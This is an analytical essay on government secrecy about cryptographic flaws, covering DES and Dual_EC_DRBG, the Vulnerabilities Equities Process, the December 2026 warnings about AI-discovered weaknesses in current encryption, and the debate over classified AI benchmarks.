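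An intruder can also take over someone else's back door. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, found unauthorised code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own constant. Outside researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced that constant in 2012, apparently to read customers' traffic.

For years, outsiders had much the same evidence about DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Each had a public design, some unexplained numbers and an agency with a motive to weaken it. Trusting the NSA would have been right about the DES tables and wrong about Dual_EC_DRBG. Good and bad advice can look identical when the reasons are secret, so a sensible reader asks how much depends on the part they cannot check. Designers can often make that part small, and many now take their constants from a source that nobody could have rigged, such as the digits of pi.

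### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The NSA's two missions conflict whenever it finds a flaw in a product that both Americans and foreign targets use. Reporting the flaw protects the Americans, but keeping it secret lets the NSA go on spying on the targets. Since about 2010, officials have decided such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), whose rules the White House published in November 2017.

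An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA. To decide whether to withhold the flaw, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it and how useful the flaw is for intelligence. Members vote if they cannot agree, and they reconsider each withheld flaw every year. The NSA provides the secretariat.

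The public sees only a few totals. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of flaws, but it is not clear from that figure how serious the others were, or how long the agency had used the disclosed ones before reporting them. An unclassified report that Senator Ron Wyden released in 2025 counted 39 flaws disclosed in 2023, ten of which officials had already considered in earlier years. It did not give the number still withheld. The rules also exempt some flaws, such as those covered by an agreement with a foreign partner. Christopher Soghoian, an independent American cybersecurity expert, became the most detailed critic of how the government handled the events of December 2026. He thinks the process is biased (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026).

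The VEP is poorly suited to those events. Officials designed it for flaws that the government finds and that one manufacturer can repair. No single manufacturer can repair a weakness in widely used mathematics, and when AI companies find such a weakness, the government cannot keep it secret without their help.

### Two sets of findings in one week

The rumours of November 2026 were about lattice results that Anthropic had privately shown to cryptographers. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind the newest encryption standards, which NIST published in 2024 after a long open competition. These standards belong to post-quantum cryptography (PQC), which is meant to withstand a future quantum computer that could break older methods such as RSA and elliptic curves.

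Knodel recounts that *Nature* speculated on 26 November about a devastating breakthrough. Anthropic published its results on Monday 30 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, the independent cryptographers who assessed them, found that the new method would need more computation than known attacks, which are already impractical. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steven Bellovin joked that using the result would require a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe.

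Two days later the government issued a warning about something else, and many people assumed it was the same thing.

| | Anthropic's lattice results | The undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they concern | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Some of the cryptography in use today, but not the post-quantum standards |
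| What the public can read | The papers | No method and no names of algorithms |
| Who has assessed them in public | Independent cryptographers | Only the companies and the government |

On 2 December, NSA (2026) advised everyone who owns, runs or supplies National Security Systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. An accompanying advisory told operators to find and remove several older encryption methods. In a joint statement the same day, ONCD (the White House's cyber office), NSA and CISA disclosed that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They judged that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", and named no company or algorithm. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, endorsed the advice.

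The official wording was inconsistent. In its separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). A significant threat need not be immediate or widespread, so both descriptions can be true, but a worried reader could hardly be expected to work that out.

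NIST (2026) published its own statement late on 3 December. It said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them. Soghoian points out that the statement seems to refer to the published lattice papers, which would mean that NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, had not commented on the undisclosed findings.

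On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) cleared up some of the confusion by confirming that the government's warning referred to weaknesses they had found separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed", and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

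### The reported pause

What happened to the companies' research is less certain. On 6 December Reuters, citing two anonymous sources, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's research had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied.

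On 8 December, the NSA denied that it was holding AI back (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The denial and the reports could both be true, since an agency could ask three companies to stop one kind of research and still believe that it was not slowing AI in general. The NSA has not said publicly whether it made such a request.

Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed less than Reuters reported. They acknowledge restricting access to the findings and strengthening safeguards on their models, including the ones they use internally, so that the models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They don't mention a pause or who might have asked for one. The proposed rules on clearances and a "first look" for the NSA also come only from anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding.

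### What the silence protected

The strongest reason for withholding the method is that replacing encryption takes years. In Shapiro and Siegel's simplest model, a slow repair favours secrecy. Bank systems, cars and industrial equipment all use encryption, and some will keep the encryption they have until they are scrapped. An executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*). Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what they found, expect to need until the first half of 2027. Publishing the method now would therefore help attackers long before most defenders could respond.

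The value of keeping the method secret depends largely on who could use it. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken any encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the method would be of little use to an ordinary criminal, and secrecy mainly keeps it from states and large companies with powerful AI, which are also the organisations most likely to find it without help.

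Withholding the algorithms' names protected less, because the NSA's advice contained clues. Within hours, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) compared the methods the NSA wanted removed with those it would tolerate for now, and concluded that a widely used family of elliptic curves was likely broken or significantly weaker than experts had thought. Filippo Valsorda maintains the Go programming language's encryption library, so his readers include many people who would have to act. Bellovin drew a similar conclusion about the curves, and took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA with long keys as a sign that AI had made no progress against RSA.

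These inferences may be wrong, and the list may reveal little. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA did not call the listed methods broken, and that none of them had been approved for National Security Systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) mentions an existing deadline of 1 January under NSA rules, so the agency also had an ordinary reason to write about the subject in December. As of 8 December, neither the companies nor the government had confirmed which algorithms were affected.

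If Valsorda is right, a foreign intelligence service now knows where to look. That may be a large part of the work, because mathematicians search much harder for something they know exists. If he is wrong, some companies may be hurrying to replace the wrong thing. The NSA could have reduced both risks by giving a plain instruction to move to PQC and sending details of interim methods only to operators who needed them. But those details were useful to many people outside government who cannot convert their systems quickly, and nobody has a list of those people.

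Secrecy also doesn't protect messages that adversaries have already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. A company that moves to PQC in 2027 protects only what it sends from then on. Months also passed between the companies' first talks with officials and the public warning, and adversaries could record traffic during that time. This hardly matters for most people. Bellovin observes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, but he doesn't mind who reads about his Amazon purchases by then.

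### What the confusion cost

Experts who tried to help often made things worse. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, told people not to ignore the warning and to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He then backed off and advised them to follow the NSA's guidelines. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) found those guidelines "not very clear". Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves to prove ownership, fell sharply in price.

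CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) called the disclosure process "messy and confusing" and described fears that parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The warning still had some of the effect the government wanted, since Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, brought forward their own plans.

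It is hard to say how much of the alarm came from secrecy. Bitcoin might have fallen further if the government had published everything. Any warning about encryption from the NSA would have frightened people, and the lattice rumours had frightened them before the agency said anything.

But officials could have avoided some of the confusion without exposing the discoveries. On 2 December, they could have said that Anthropic and OpenAI's findings were separate from those in the lattice papers. This gave attackers no method, yet officials left the companies to say it three days later. NIST could have issued a statement at the same time as the NSA and said which findings it had assessed. The agencies could also have agreed on one description of the threat. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, which may explain why the statements fitted together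 so poorly.

### How long such a secret can last

Governments and companies used to be able to keep mathematical discoveries secret for years. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis to themselves from 1974 until 1990. British government mathematicians invented public-key cryptography, the basis of secure web traffic, in the early 1970s, and American academics reinvented it within a few years. Both secrets ended when other human researchers made the same discoveries independently.

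In 2026 two companies reached their findings within months of each other. They may not have found exactly the same thing, since they said only that they "separately found weaknesses". They are also less independent than an American company and a Chinese one would be, because they hire from the same small group of people, train similar models on similar material and hear the same rumours. Even so, two successes so close together suggest that the discoveries don't depend on one exceptional person or one unusual model. The old rediscovery rates for software flaws are probably too low for work like this.

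Suppose, with invented numbers, that three other organisations have good enough AI and each has a 30% chance of making the discovery in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, in the first year, and 88% within two years. Most federal agencies would still be converting their systems then. A foreign service that succeeded would presumably tell nobody, so Americans might go on believing the secret was safe.

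One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that China's models are only 90 days behind American ones. A gap in general ability doesn't directly predict how long a particular discovery will take, because that also depends on computing power and on whether anyone decides to look. But if the gap is anywhere near that short, the government should plan on a head start of months. That would help protect the most important systems first, but it wouldn't cover a migration that lasts until 2035.

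The NSA may already have known about the weaknesses, though no public evidence shows that it did. It employs many mathematicians and has never had to publish their results. Soghoian asks who found the weaknesses first, and accepts that only people with access to classified information can answer. If the NSA had known for years, its silence would have left Americans exposed to anyone else who found them.

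### Soghoian's criticism and the case for delay

Soghoian objects mainly to how the government handled who would speak publicly. NIST is responsible for the civilian standards, yet it published one short statement, which he could not find linked from its home page or news pages. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, partly because of Dual_EC_DRBG. The independent experts who could have explained the matter stayed quiet. As Soghoian understands it, those who know have promised secrecy and would lose access to the most important event in their field if they spoke. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government.

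He also worries about haste. Organisations spent years planning and testing their year 2000 repairs, but a company that panics may try to replace its encryption in weeks, which costs more and can bring down important systems. He has not estimated that cost, and apparently nobody else has. But his argument holds even if the cost is small, because a clearer statement would have been almost free.

His criticism of NIST for not naming the algorithms is less convincing, although he counts this among the most important gaps in its statement. Naming them would help companies decide which systems to convert first and spare the owners of unaffected systems some anxiety. It would also let every well-equipped attacker know what to target years before most defenders can finish moving. His proposal to brief outside cryptographers would not solve this problem, because they would have to either keep the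 names secret, as they do now, or publish them.

Those who defend delay can point out that knowing the secret would change little about what readers should do. The post-quantum standards are unaffected, so nearly everyone should move to them, whichever older method has the weakness. Knodel's argument for waiting, which she made about the lattice results, applies at least as well to findings that might do real damage. On a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and defended the government's role in deciding "who sees what when".

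Following this advice also requires less trust than adopting DES or Dual_EC_DRBG did. The NSA is recommending standards that came out of an open competition, and outsiders, now including Anthropic's models, have spent years trying to break them. Someone who suspects the NSA's motives can read the standards, or combine a new method with an old one so that an attacker has to defeat both. The secret reason affects how quickly to switch more than which standards to adopt, and a company that switches too quickly loses money but doesn't expose its secrets.

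The defence weakens as time passes. For a few months, an organisation can accept being told to hurry without being told why. By the third year, it will find a costly conversion harder to justify to its owners, especially if nothing has visibly gone wrong. The government could address this by committing to name the affected algorithms after a set date or event, such as the conversion of the main web browsers and banks. Neither the agencies nor the companies have announced such a date or event. NIST has promised only a faster timetable for retiring the older standards, and the order in which it retires them may reveal which algorithms are affected.

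On balance, officials were right to withhold the method. Withholding the names was defensible at first but probably achieved less than they hoped. Soghoian's strongest criticism is of the clumsy way the announcement was made, because the clumsiness protected nothing.

The case for pausing research is weaker than the case for delaying publication. Supporters of a pause can argue that China cannot steal a discovery nobody has made, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared such a theft. But a pause also stops American defenders from learning what else needs replacing, while foreign researchers carry on. Anthropic and OpenAI made this point in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, found that large companies and independent experts agreed that controls on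 research would harm national security. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Clearances would create another problem, because some non-American cryptographers might be forbidden to read their own work once the government classified it, according to one of Reuters' sources.

### When the test itself is secret

The government keeps secret how it judges AI models, as well as how to protect them. A June 2026 executive order, separate from the one on encryption, set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order also provides for a classified benchmark, or standard test, for "covered frontier models". It disclaims any licensing requirement, although a Lawfare article that October called the result a licensing system in practice. In November The Information reported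 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several models, which suggests that the tests have consequences. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. But he doesn't name the models or his sources, and it isn't clear that the classified benchmark played any part in those decisions.

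Secret advice can't help a company that never receives it, but a secret test can still measure that company's model, and may do so more accurately than a public one. Developers who know the questions can train a model to answer them without changing its general abilities, and published questions may also end up in training data by accident. A model that had only learned to refuse 200 published requests for help with a weapon would look safe but might not be. The contents of a test can also be dangerous, because a good test of whether a model can break codes or design a pathogen needs to include correct answers. A foreign intelligence service could also learn something about the weaknesses of American systems from a list of the abilities that most worry the NSA.

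These are all good reasons to hide questions and answers. Schools do the same with exams, but they publish the syllabus, the pass mark and how to appeal. An AI developer needs the equivalent even more than it needs the reasons behind advice. It can ignore voluntary advice it doesn't believe, but a failed test could delay a product worth billions of dollars. If the classified benchmark also determines which models count as "covered", a developer without cleared staff may not know whether the framework applies to its next model until the government tells it.

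If officials publish the pass mark, however, a developer could aim for a score just below it or release a model in stages to stay under it. Officials may therefore want to avoid publishing the exact threshold, just as nuclear regulators don't publish the size of the attack that a plant must withstand. But nuclear operators can see that figure, and a developer should at least see the threshold that applies to it.

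Secrecy also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Shumow and Ferguson found the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG using only the published text. Outsiders cannot check a classified benchmark this way, though it might contain wrong answers, measure the wrong ability or favor one company's models over another's. Ordinary benchmarks written by careful researchers often contain mistakes, and there is no reason to think officials make fewer.

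The government could fix much of this without revealing any questions still in use. It could publish what the tests cover, who runs them, what happens after a failure and how a developer can challenge a result. Reviewers with security clearances but no stake in the outcome could check the questions. Before using each question, officials could also publish its cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the question. When they later retired the questions and released the harmless ones, anyone could use the fingerprints to confirm that these were the questions the government had asked.

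The case for keeping benchmark questions secret doesn't justify the administration's full refusal, which also covers information about the framework. Developers might not want rivals to learn when they submitted a model, and officials may still be changing the rules, but those are reasons to remove some details or wait a few weeks. They don't justify preventing developers, or members of the public who will use their models, from finding out how the government decides that a model is safe enough to release.
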